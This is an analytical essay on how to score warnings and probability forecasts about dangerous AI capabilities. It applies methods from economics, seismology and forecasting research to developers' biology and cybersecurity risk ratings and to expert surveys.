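A forecaster who does not know how dangerous a situation is learns something from every year in which nothing happens. Suppose an event arrives at a constant hazard rate of λ events per year, and the forecaster is very unsure what λ is. A Gamma distribution with shape 1 and a rate parameter of 2 years describes that uncertainty. It has density 2e^(−2λ) and a mean of half an event per year.

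If λ were known, the chance of no event in T years would be e^(−λT). Multiplying the density by this chance gives a function proportional to e^(−(2 + T)λ), which is the same kind of distribution with 2 + T in place of 2. Averaging over all values of λ then gives

chance of the event in the next t years = t / (2 + T + t)

At the start, when T is 0, the chance of the event within 12 months is 1/3, or 33%. After two years without the event, it is 1/5, or 20%.

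The estimate falls to 20% because the quiet years show that the rate is probably lower than it first seemed. A forecaster who was already certain of the rate would stay at 33% however many quiet years passed. New evidence about capability can push the estimate back up.

| Forecaster | Chance within 12 months, at the start | After two uneventful years |
|---|---|---|
| Very unsure of the rate | 33% | 20% |
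| Fairly sure of it: Gamma with shape 10 and 24.2 years | 33% | 31% |
| Certain of it | 33% | 33% |
| Very unsure, but new evidence doubles the rate | 33% | 33% |
| Very unsure, but new evidence triples the rate | 33% | 43% |

An uncertain forecaster who repeats the same 33% warning after two quiet years is therefore making a new claim, that something has doubled the hazard rate, and should be able to say what it was. In cybersecurity, a developer could point to Epoch AI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it would take a lot of judgement to estimate from a jump in test scores how much the hazard rate had risen. In biology, OpenAI's tests are close to saturation and would provide much weaker evidence.

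A year without the predicted event should lower trust in a warning only if people would have noticed the event. Nobody has directly measured whether the newest models cross the biology thresholds, so two years without an announced crossing would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A year without harm from a model with safeguards is also poor evidence that a copy without them would be safe.

### Keeping score

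Katja Grace argues on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, that people have become too afraid of giving a warning that comes to nothing. The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but people are now accused of "crying wolf" for honest alarms about things that turned out well. Several people have asked her whether AI safety advocates cried wolf over an early GPT model. She does not know of any who did, but thinks that hurrying to deny it concedes too much, because it implies that even one such warning would have been shameful.

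If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as responding to an alarm, the village should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. The lookout should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. A perfectly calibrated lookout who followed this rule might find that 99% of their alarms were false. This calculation assumes that responding always saves the flock and that the villagers respond as readily to the hundredth alarm as to the first, though real villagers might not.

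Grace acknowledges that this argument could excuse anyone, because a person who always claims to have meant a small chance has "plausible deniability" for any number of alarms. She proposes collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them, which she considers far better than denouncing every warning that doesn't come true.

Scoring would also show how much of the complaint is true. Opponents of a Californian AI safety bill may have been treating calls for caution as predictions of disaster when they said that safety advocates had worried about each size of model in turn and been wrong each time. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked for a link to one prediction of AI danger that had proved false, and the replies did not provide one. That is weak evidence that none exists, but critics who want to count failed predictions have to produce them. Defenders of the warnings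 should likewise say which predictions could have failed.

Track records provide little evidence about very rare events. If someone repeatedly warns of a 1% chance of catastrophe, 69 separate occasions must pass without one to halve the odds of that claim relative to a rival claim of zero risk. No developer will release that many comparable models before people have to decide whether to trust it. A useful record has to come from predictions that can be checked often, such as the next model's score on a named test or the result of an uplift trial. Accurate forecasts of this kind earn a developer some trust about capabilities, but not necessarily about misuse. Clark's team foresaw what language models would do but misjudged how soon and how badly people would misuse them.

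## Scoring forecasts whose time windows overlap

A record of forecasts with overlapping periods contains much less evidence than its length suggests.

Suppose a developer warns every three months, from month 0 to month 27, that some event has a 40% chance of happening within the next 12 months. The event happens at month 30, after ten warnings.

| Warnings given at months | Windows end at months | Did the event come in time? | Squared gap for each |
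|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 12 to 27 | No | 0.16 |
| 18, 21, 24, 27 | 30 to 39 | Yes | 0.36 |

The Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Calibration looks perfect because the developer said 40% every time and four of the ten warnings came true, but a single event accounts for all four successes.

The perfect calibration is a coincidence of timing. When a forecaster issues quarterly warnings with 12-month windows until the event happens, the last four come true and all the earlier ones fail, whatever the forecaster knew. The share that come true therefore depends only on how long the event takes to happen. It would have been 80% if the event had happened at month 15, after five warnings, and 20% if it had happened at month 60, after twenty.

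### Keeping only separate windows

One remedy is to score only warnings whose windows don't overlap, but the choice of starting month is arbitrary. Starting at month 0, for example, leaves three forecasts, from months 0, 12 and 24, of which the last comes true.

| First warning scored | Warnings kept | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0, 12, 24 | 1 of 3 | 0.227 |
| Month 3 | 3, 15, 27 | 1 of 3 | 0.227 |
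| Month 6 | 6, 18 | 1 of 2 | 0.260 |
| Month 9 | 9, 21 | 1 of 2 | 0.260 |

The developer's forecast never changed, but it scores slightly better or slightly worse than a coin-toss guess (0.25) depending on where the judge starts.

The same thing happens with far more data. *Estimating the Risk-Return Trade-off with Overlapping Data Inference* (Hedegaard and Hodrick, 2016) examines how much extra return investors get when the stock market becomes riskier. A "month" of trading can begin on any day, so Hedegaard and Hodrick divided the same daily prices into months using every possible starting day. For 1955 to 2011, the estimated trade-off ranged from 2.4 to 4.1. Ordinary calendar months gave 3.0, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level, although most of the other starting days gave significant results. They then combined all the starting days into one estimate of 3.35. They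 could do this because they had 57 years of prices, and they warn that their method relies on samples much longer than the overlap, whereas in the ten-warning example the overlap is most of the sample.

### The effective number of forecasts

The effective number of forecasts is how many independent forecasts a correlated set is worth as evidence. It comes from comparing two averages. If n forecasts have scores with the same variance σ², and scores k places apart have correlation ρₖ, the variance of their average is

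(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The factor (1 − k/n) is there because a series of n forecasts contains only n − k pairs that are k places apart. The average of N independent scores would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) gives the correlations the formula needs for moving averages of independent data. If each window covers W periods, two windows that start h periods apart have a correlation of (W − h)/W, which is the share of periods they have in common. This correlation is not evidence of foresight, because 36-month averages starting one month apart have a correlation of 0.97 even when nobody can predict the next month from the past.

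When warnings are issued quarterly and each covers 12 months, consecutive warnings share three of their four quarters and have a correlation of about 0.75. The correlation is 0.5 for warnings two quarters apart and 0.25 for warnings three quarters apart. For ten warnings, weighting each correlation by the number of pairs at that distance divided by ten gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 1.25. The effective number of independent warnings is therefore 10 / (1 + 2 × 1.25), or about 2.9.

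The correlations are approximate because a warning has a yes-or-no outcome, not an average. If the event had an independent 12% chance of happening each quarter, the exact values would be 0.70, 0.44 and 0.20, and the ten warnings would count as much as 3.1 independent ones. Warning more often would not help, since 28 monthly warnings over the same period would count as much as about 2.7.

Weather forecasters have a much easier problem because each of their forecasts concerns a different day. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tested 61 forecasts, spaced six days apart and each made 35 days ahead. The correlation between the errors of consecutive forecasts was only 0.08. If the errors of forecasts further apart are uncorrelated, then by the formula the 61 forecasts are equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

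Even 2.9 overstates the number of independent forecasts the developer has made, because the formula applies to a long history in which events recur. A model crosses a given threshold for the first time only once, so the estimate still rests on a single event.

### Why corrected standard errors don't help much

Economists who forecast returns over several years from monthly data face the same overlap, and they usually keep all the forecasts and widen the margin of error. Write γⱼ for the covariance between outcomes j places apart, with γ₀ as the ordinary variance. The corrected variance of the average is then

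(1/n) × [γ₀ + 2 Σ wⱼ γⱼ]

The methods differ in the weights wⱼ. Hansen and Hodrick's method, from 1980, gives full weight to every gap at which windows overlap and none to longer gaps. Newey and West's, from 1987, uses weights that shrink steadily as the gap grows. *Time Series Econometrics*, a set of course notes from the American Economic Association, gives these weights as 1 − j/m, where m is a cut-off the analyst chooses. Shrinking the weights prevents the estimated variance from being negative, which can happen with Hansen and Hodrick's method.

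In the ten-warning example the covariances are 0.24, 0.164, 0.088 and 0.012 for gaps of zero to three quarters. With a cut-off of four, the methods give these margins for the 40% of warnings that came true:

| Method | Standard error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the warnings as independent | 15 points | 10% to 70% |
| Newey-West | 24 points | −7% to 87% |
| Hansen-Hodrick | 28 points | −14% to 94% |

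The corrections rightly widen the first range, which is far too narrow. But they also produce negative values, which are impossible for a share of correct warnings. The formulas need many events to estimate how outcomes vary together, and here all four covariances come from a series that switched only once, from "no" to "yes".

*Overlapping data and hedge funds* reports that tests using the Newey-West method reject true hypotheses at the wrong rate even with a thousand observations. In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) examined regressions that predict long-run returns from a slow-moving variable such as the dividend yield. They were surprised to find that using every overlapping window made the estimates more biased than using separate windows. In one simulation with 300 months of data and five-year windows, which leaves only five separate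 windows, the bias was 29% larger with overlapping windows. That figure doesn't carry over to an average of forecast scores, which is not a regression, but the result is a good reason not to assume that adding overlapping observations does no harm.

Another method is the block bootstrap. The analyst makes thousands of artificial records by drawing blocks of neighbouring forecasts at random from the real record, which keeps the correlation inside each block. The analyst then measures how much the average score varies across these records. *corrscore* (Nguyen, 2026), a paper on software for scoring forecasts, recommends trying several block lengths and reporting the least favourable result.

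If we resample the ten-warning example in blocks of four, about one in 22 of the artificial records contains no successes, and others contain the same event two or three times. Because the original record has only one event, resampling can't show whether another would have come at month 10 or month 60.

### Scoring each quarter once

It is better to score forecasts on whether the event happens in each quarter, because quarters don't overlap. A 40% chance over a year, spread evenly, is a chance of 1 − 0.6^(1/4), or about 12%, in each quarter that starts before the event has happened.

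The natural score is logarithmic. This section omits the minus sign, so totals are negative and a total closer to zero is better. If qᵢ is the chance given for quarter i, the score is ln(1 − qᵢ) for each quarter without the event and ln(qᵢ) for the quarter in which it happens. The ten-warning series has nine quarters without the event and one with it.

| Forecast | Nine quiet quarters | Quarter of the event | Total |
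|---|---|---|---|
| 12% a quarter (40% a year) | −1.15 | −2.12 | −3.27 |
| 5% a quarter (19% a year) | −0.46 | −3.00 | −3.46 |
| 30% a quarter (76% a year) | −3.21 | −1.20 | −4.41 |

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. The total is therefore the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole history, nine quarters without the event and then the event, with each quarter counted once.

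The totals in the first two rows differ by 0.19, and e^0.19 is about 1.2, so the history was about 1.2 times as probable under the 40% forecast as under the 19% forecast. It was about three times as probable under the 40% forecast as under the 76% forecast. The best constant forecast would have been 10% a quarter, with a total of −3.25. A common rule for a rough 95% range keeps every rate whose total is within 1.92 of the best. Here that range runs from 2% to 84% a year, so ten warnings over two and a half years are enough to rule out only extreme rates.

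That range is almost useless, but it is honest, whereas the original calibration check made 40% look exactly right.

Quarterly scoring also doesn't require independent forecasts. The forecasts are never independent, because each forecaster has seen the earlier outcomes. In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) treat each forecast as a statement about the next event given everything that came before. Given that history, the gap between a score and its expected value averages zero, and these gaps cancel out over a long series even when the forecasts depend on one another. Their results require many outcomes, so they justify the method but don't make a record of one event more informative.

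Developers should publish the chance for each quarter in advance, because spreading the 40% evenly across the window is an assumption. A developer who believed the event was always at least nine months away would have put the whole 40% in the last quarter of each window. That developer would have given the event no chance in the quarter when it came, which gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

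Several forecasts also cover the same quarter. Four warnings covered the quarter in which the event occurred. The totals above use only the latest of these, so they test whether a forecaster can predict an event three months ahead. To test predictions nine to twelve months ahead, a judge should score the earliest of the four in the same way and keep it in a separate total. Combining all four in one total would count the same quarter more than once.

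Ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed beforehand, but this series ends because the event happened. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) instead uses e-values, measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop. The ratio of 1.2 is an e-value for testing the hypothesis that the true chance was 5% a quarter. Rejecting that hypothesis at the 5% level would take an e-value of 20. The tradeoff is lower statistical power. In the paper's simulations, e-values detected the better of two short-range forecasts less often than a conventional test did.

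### A series with no event yet

A judge who looked at the example just before month 30 would have found six failed warnings, four undecided ones and no successes. Under quarterly scoring, only the current quarter is undecided. Each completed quarter adds ln(1 − q), and the total is a provisional score.

Until the event happens, the provisional score always favours whoever gave it the lowest chance. After nine quarters without the event, the developer had a score of −1.15 and a rival who said 5% a quarter had −0.46, so the evidence favoured the rival by two to one. A second rival, who said zero, had a perfect score. When the event happened, the developer had given it 2.4 times the probability that the first rival had, which was just enough to put the developer ahead, and the second rival's score fell to minus infinity. An unfinished series can therefore discredit a high forecast, but it can't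 show that the event was impossible.

Twelve-month windows can also bias scores while a series is unfinished. A warning can come true at any point in its window, but it can't fail until the window closes. If a judge scores many series together and counts each warning as soon as its outcome is known, successes are counted earlier than failures and the forecasters look more accurate than they are. Quarterly scoring greatly reduces this bias because each outcome is known within three months.

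### Many false alarms and one hit

A threshold can be crossed for the first time only once, so a series of forecasts for separate periods has at most one hit, and every warning before that hit is a false alarm. If the true chance is 12% a quarter, the crossing takes 8.3 quarters on average. A forecaster who warns every quarter and states exactly the right probability should therefore expect about seven false alarms for each hit. That false-alarm ratio of 88% mainly reflects how rare the event is.

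The stopping point also distorts averages across forecasters. If many forecasters each follow a different event with a true chance of 12% a quarter, and each stops when the event happens, their hit rates will average about 29%, more than twice the true figure. This is because a forecaster whose event happens in the first quarter has a hit rate of 100%, which counts as much in the average as the low rate of someone who waited years. A judge should instead divide the total number of events by the total number of quarters, including those from series that haven't ended, which gives about 12%.

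### Signal windows for financial crises

Most warnings about AI models are either on or off, with no probability attached, so they can't be given a logarithmic score. Economists and seismologists have long scored warnings of this kind.

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a system for monitoring economic indicators such as exports. When an indicator passes a threshold, this counts as a signal that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, tested the system for the US Federal Reserve and sorted every month into one of four cells.

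| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)], the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. A ratio of zero is perfect, and an indicator with a ratio of one or more is no help. Each indicator's threshold is the value that minimizes this ratio.

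In the ten-warning example, counted in quarters with a 12-month window, A is 4, B is 6, and C and D are zero. The ratio is 1 because a signal that is always on is as common before a crisis as at any other time. This is a far better assessment of the warnings than calling them perfectly calibrated.

The share of signals followed by the event, A/(A + B), is easier to manipulate than the noise-to-signal ratio. Edison notes that Kaminsky and colleagues chose the 24-month window "somewhat arbitrarily". If a judge allowed the developer 24 months instead of 12, eight of the ten warnings would count as correct instead of four, but the noise-to-signal ratio would still be 1.

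Edison's results also show how overlapping signals can make an indicator look better than it is. Across 28 countries, the exchange rate, adjusted for inflation and compared with its trend, had the best noise-to-signal ratio. But it ranked fifteenth when Edison counted how many crises each indicator had signalled at least once. Before some crises the currency had been overvalued for a long time, and each of those months counted as a separate good signal. Before many others, the indicator gave no signal. Export growth had a worse ratio but signalled 72% of the 89 crises for which there were data. Anyone scoring repeated warnings should therefore report both the noise-to-signal ratio and the share of events signalled, because one well-signalled event can otherwise hide several misses. Edison judged the system's record mixed, with many missed crises and false alarms, and recommended it as a diagnostic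 tool alongside ordinary monitoring.

### The Molchan diagram

Seismologists plot the same trade-off on a Molchan diagram, which shows the miss rate, ν, against the fraction of space and time that alarms occupy (Zechar and Jordan, 2008, *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*). For AI warnings, only time matters, so τ here is the fraction of time under alarm.

A forecaster who never raises an alarm is at τ = 0 and ν = 1, and one whose alarm is always on is at τ = 1 and ν = 0. Random guessing should fall on the straight line between them, ν + τ = 1, since alarms that cover 30% of the time at random should catch 30% of events. Skill is the distance below that line, which Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, measures by the largest value of 1 − ν − τ. The permanent alarm misses no events, but its skill is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*,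 similarly point out that an alarm covering the whole study area and period is certain to succeed but provides no information.

The ten-warning series is such an alarm, on from month 0 until the event. If the study period also starts at month 0, τ is 1. A judge who started the study 30 months earlier would get τ = 0.5 and a skill of 0.5 from the same warnings. The start date must therefore be chosen independently of the warnings, such as the date when the developer first had a policy.

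Molchan cautions that the skill estimate is unstable when there are few events, and a binomial test shows how unstable. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) describes the version that Zechar and Jordan developed. If alarms cover a fraction τ of the time, the number of hits expected by chance among N events follows a binomial distribution. The alarms show significant skill only if the probability of getting at least as many hits by chance is 5% or less. When every event was a hit, that probability is τ^N.

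| Events, all of them hits | Most time that alarms may cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

To pass this test with a single event, an alarm could last no more than six weeks of a 30-month period. OpenAI's biology warnings don't pass. Suppose its record begins on 31 January 2024, with its first study of the subject, and the alarm began on 25 February 2025, when it wrote "on the cusp". The alarm then lasted 142 of the 533 days before OpenAI first treated a model as High, so an alarm of that length placed at random would have had a 27% chance of covering the event.

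The test is even a little lenient, because OpenAI did not set an alarm of fixed length. *Aperiodicity in one-way Markov cycles and repeat times of large earthquakes* (2011) analyses a strategy in which the alarm goes on some time after the last earthquake and stays on until the next. Such an alarm can't fail once it has started, so the only skill is in starting it before the next earthquake but late enough to be useful.

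Calendar time may also be the wrong measure of how much an alarm covers. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a version of the diagram that gives more weight to places with more past earthquakes, because otherwise a forecaster could look skilful just by raising alarms in Japan. Molchan proves that the diagonal represents all guessing strategies only when the weights match the rates at which events occur. Developers usually announce that a model has reached a threshold when they release it. A forecaster who warned only before major launches would therefore look skilful if alarms were measured by calendar time, so it is fairer to measure them by the share of major releases they cover.

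Luen and Stark think that beating random guesses is too easy a test. They tried a deliberately simple rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The rule predicted about 5% of the earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, far more than when they shuffled the dates (P < 0.001). It succeeded only because earthquakes come in clusters. They argue that a prediction method has little value unless it beats such a rule, just as a meteorologist should do better than predicting that tomorrow's weather will match today's.

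For OpenAI's biology ratings, the equivalent rule is that the next flagship model will get the same rating as the last. That rule was right every time from July 2025 to November 2026, so a warning that the next model would again be High could not have beaten it. OpenAI's warnings could have beaten the rule only at the change from o3 to ChatGPT agent, the one time it would have failed.

### Several companies and shared tests

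Warnings from different companies might seem to solve the shortage of events. If m series have the same correlation ρ with one another, though, the formula for the effective number becomes

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between any two series, ρ, were 0.6, six series (say, three companies in two fields) would provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Adding companies could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.7. Nobody has measured ρ for AI warnings, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

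The companies' models improve for similar reasons and at similar times. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their firm biology warnings one day apart in February 2025 and applied stricter safeguards eight weeks apart. Anthropic's decision may also have made OpenAI's easier. Scores in different fields are also connected, because a model with better general reasoning can do better on both virology questions and hacking exercises.

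Warnings based on the same test share its errors. If the answers to a popular benchmark leak into training data, every developer that relies on it will see an alarming rise in scores, and one fault will cause several false alarms. Similarly, the floor effect in the Boston laboratory trial weakened the evidence about three companies' models at once.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings are correlated, so a judge who has scored one has already learned much of what they could learn from scoring the other. The correlation does not make either warning wrong.

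### How many tests the AI record contains

For future warnings, the best method is to score each named event quarter by quarter with the logarithmic score and compare the result with the score of a simple rival forecast. Most warnings published so far allow only alarm-based scoring, and a judge should count by event instead of by warning.

| Event forecast | Warnings that share it | Settled tests |
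|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next model needs stricter biology safeguards | February 2025 | 1 |
| An OpenAI model reaches High in biology | February, April and June 2025 | 1, if a precautionary rating counts |
| A Gemini model reaches the critical cyber level within months | Mid-2025 | 1 (it did not) |
| An OpenAI model reaches High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | 1 |
| Models fill in the missing steps for biological weapons | Amodei, July 2023 | 0, because nobody has measured the ability |
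| Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research | November 2026 | 0, still open |

The table leaves out OpenAI's August 2026 statement that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, because the statement described a model OpenAI was already testing. The four remaining tests would be equivalent to 2.3 independent tests if their correlation were 0.25, and to 1.6 if it were 0.5, so the whole public record amounts to roughly two independent tests of developers' foresight. In at least two of the four, the developer's own precautionary decision determined the result.

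Three of the four forecast events happened, each after a warning. The cyber record also contains three events that nobody had forecast: the partly automated espionage campaign, the break-ins during tests and the weaknesses in cryptography. If those count as targets, developers correctly forecast three of the six events. That result would be significant at the 5% level only if alarms covered no more than about 15% of the time, and OpenAI's biology alarm alone covered 27% of its period.

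## Expert forecasts with numbers, and tests of how they were revised

Companies rarely attach probabilities to their warnings, but outside forecasters often do, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Most of the wrong forecasts predicted that models would pass tests later than they did. The largest error in the other direction was overestimating what novices would manage to do in a laboratory.

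### Forecasts about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Most participants expected AI to match the team after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, so most participants' forecasts were more than five years too late.

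The participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Those numbers imply that the expert gave the capability at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. (Medians of different questions don't have to fit together exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

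Experts who believed their own answers should have raised their forecasts towards 1.5% once a model had the capability. Parry and colleagues later asked a different group of 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median forecast was still 0.3%. The second group may have thought a test score was weak evidence about real attacks. That would be reasonable, but it suggests the 1.5% was a poor prediction of what informed people would think once a model passed the test.

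The second group made the opposite error about the Boston laboratory trial, overestimating how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks. Only 5.2% did, while virologists had predicted 40%, the largest overestimate, and superforecasters 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They also predicted that their median would be 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. If a repeat of the trial finds that, their new estimates can be compared with this prediction.

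### Forecasts about ratings and test scores

Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Three of the questions with answers clear enough to score were about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risks.

| OpenAI's rating by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
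|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear risk rises to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy risk rises to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the first row, it would be 0.14. In AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the organisers expected to leave that row's question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the framework it referred to. They later resolved it as "yes".

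Epoch AI suggests that GPT-5.2 met the old definition of High, which required a model to enable anyone with basic training to create a threat. OpenAI had called its High ratings precautionary. The 30% was therefore too low as a forecast of what OpenAI would announce, but nobody has shown that it was too low for what novices could do.

Three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Yet they expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, and the actual figure was 82%. Exaggeration driven by worry should have made their forecast too high, not too low. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave the best existing score as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores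 that might attract scrutiny.

Their other technical forecasts were closer. They expected scores of 1.1 on a test of machine-learning research and 88% on a software engineering test, and the actual results were 1.13 and 80.9%. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high.

Forecasters in a newer exercise also seem to have expected progress later than it came. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the model completes at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast the longest time horizon any model would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before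 the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model before the survey began, so the panel mostly misjudged a capability that already existed.

| Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best virology team after 2030 | o3, by April 2025 | Late |
| 30% chance that OpenAI reports High in biology by end of 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 | Too low |
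| Cybench score of 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too low |
| Time horizon of 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |
| 27% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | Too high |

These errors, which put progress too late, are evidence against the claim that people who worry about AI always expect danger too soon. They don't show that the companies' warnings were right, because those warnings came from different people with different incentives. Most of the errors were also in forecasts about tests, and the one forecast of physical work was far too high.

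### What sound revision looks like

Most forecasts about AI can't be checked against outcomes yet, but we can still examine how forecasters revise them. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test for fixed-event forecasts, a series of forecasts about the same event by the same date. If a forecaster uses all the available information, each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones.

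Suppose someone raises a forecast from 20% to 30% and already expects the next review to bring it to 40%. The evidence for 40% must then be partly in hand, and the forecaster should move now. If pₜ is the forecast at time t, the requirement is that

average of (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) × (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) = 0

over many series. A positive average means that forecasters move too slowly, so that one rise tends to precede another. A negative average means that they tend to take back part of each change. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

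Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that the direction of the next revision can still be highly predictable under this rule. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that the newspaper will make them surer. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

The same is true of forecasts with a deadline. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a model crosses some threshold, given that none has crossed it before.

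| Quiet quarters so far | Chance of a crossing by the end of the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 0% |

The forecast falls after every quarter in which nothing happens, which looks like the slow drift that Nordhaus found. But in the first quarter, for example, the forecast has a 90% chance of falling to 27% and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, which average out at the 34% it started at. Someone who tests only the series in which nothing happened will therefore wrongly conclude that a good forecaster revises too slowly.

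Carlsmith also says that forecasters should think there is at most a 1 in x chance that their probability will later rise to x times its current value. A developer that sees a 5% chance of a threshold being reached by some date should therefore see at most a 10% chance that its estimate for that date will ever rise to 50%. If a third of many independent 5% forecasts later rose to 50%, the original forecasts were too low, whether or not the thresholds were eventually reached.

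### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that looks at the size of the revisions. They define

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra, since for a single revision

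movement − fall in uncertainty = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The first factor is known at time t, and the second averages zero because a rational forecaster's expected next revision is zero. When movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the result. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

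A forecaster might give a 20% chance that a model will cross a threshold by a fixed date, then revise that forecast until a model crosses it.

| Revision | Squared movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 to 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 |

Movement adds up to 0.46, while uncertainty falls from 0.16 to zero. The movement is nearly three times what the rule predicts on average, so the forecaster looks erratic. Nordhaus's test also suggests this, because each of the first four revisions is followed by one in the opposite direction, the last of which is a large increase.

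One path is very weak evidence, though. Most of the movement comes from the final jump, which occurred because the event happened. Someone who stayed at 20% until the crossing would have shown movement of 0.64, and a 20% event should happen one time in five. Because a rational forecaster's movement can't be negative and must average 0.16, it can reach 0.46 in at most 0.16/0.46, or 35%, of cases. A rational forecaster could therefore produce that much movement fairly often.

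Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter limit for single series. For a forecast that starts at 20%, movement would have to exceed about 2.2, equivalent to about 55 swings of 20 percentage points, before a judge could reject rational updating at the 5% level. A single series can never fail the test for moving too little, because a forecaster may rationally move gradually towards certainty when nothing happens.

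### Testing many forecasts together

The test becomes useful when a judge pools many series. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take seven paths like the one above. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In a large sports-betting market, the movement in prices nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations.

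Forecasters can revise too much because they overreact to news or give too little weight to prior knowledge, and too little because they ignore news or hold on to an old opinion. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same equality to test whether the error depends on the strength of the news. With enough AI forecasts, a judge could compare revisions after a routine benchmark result with revisions after a large laboratory trial.

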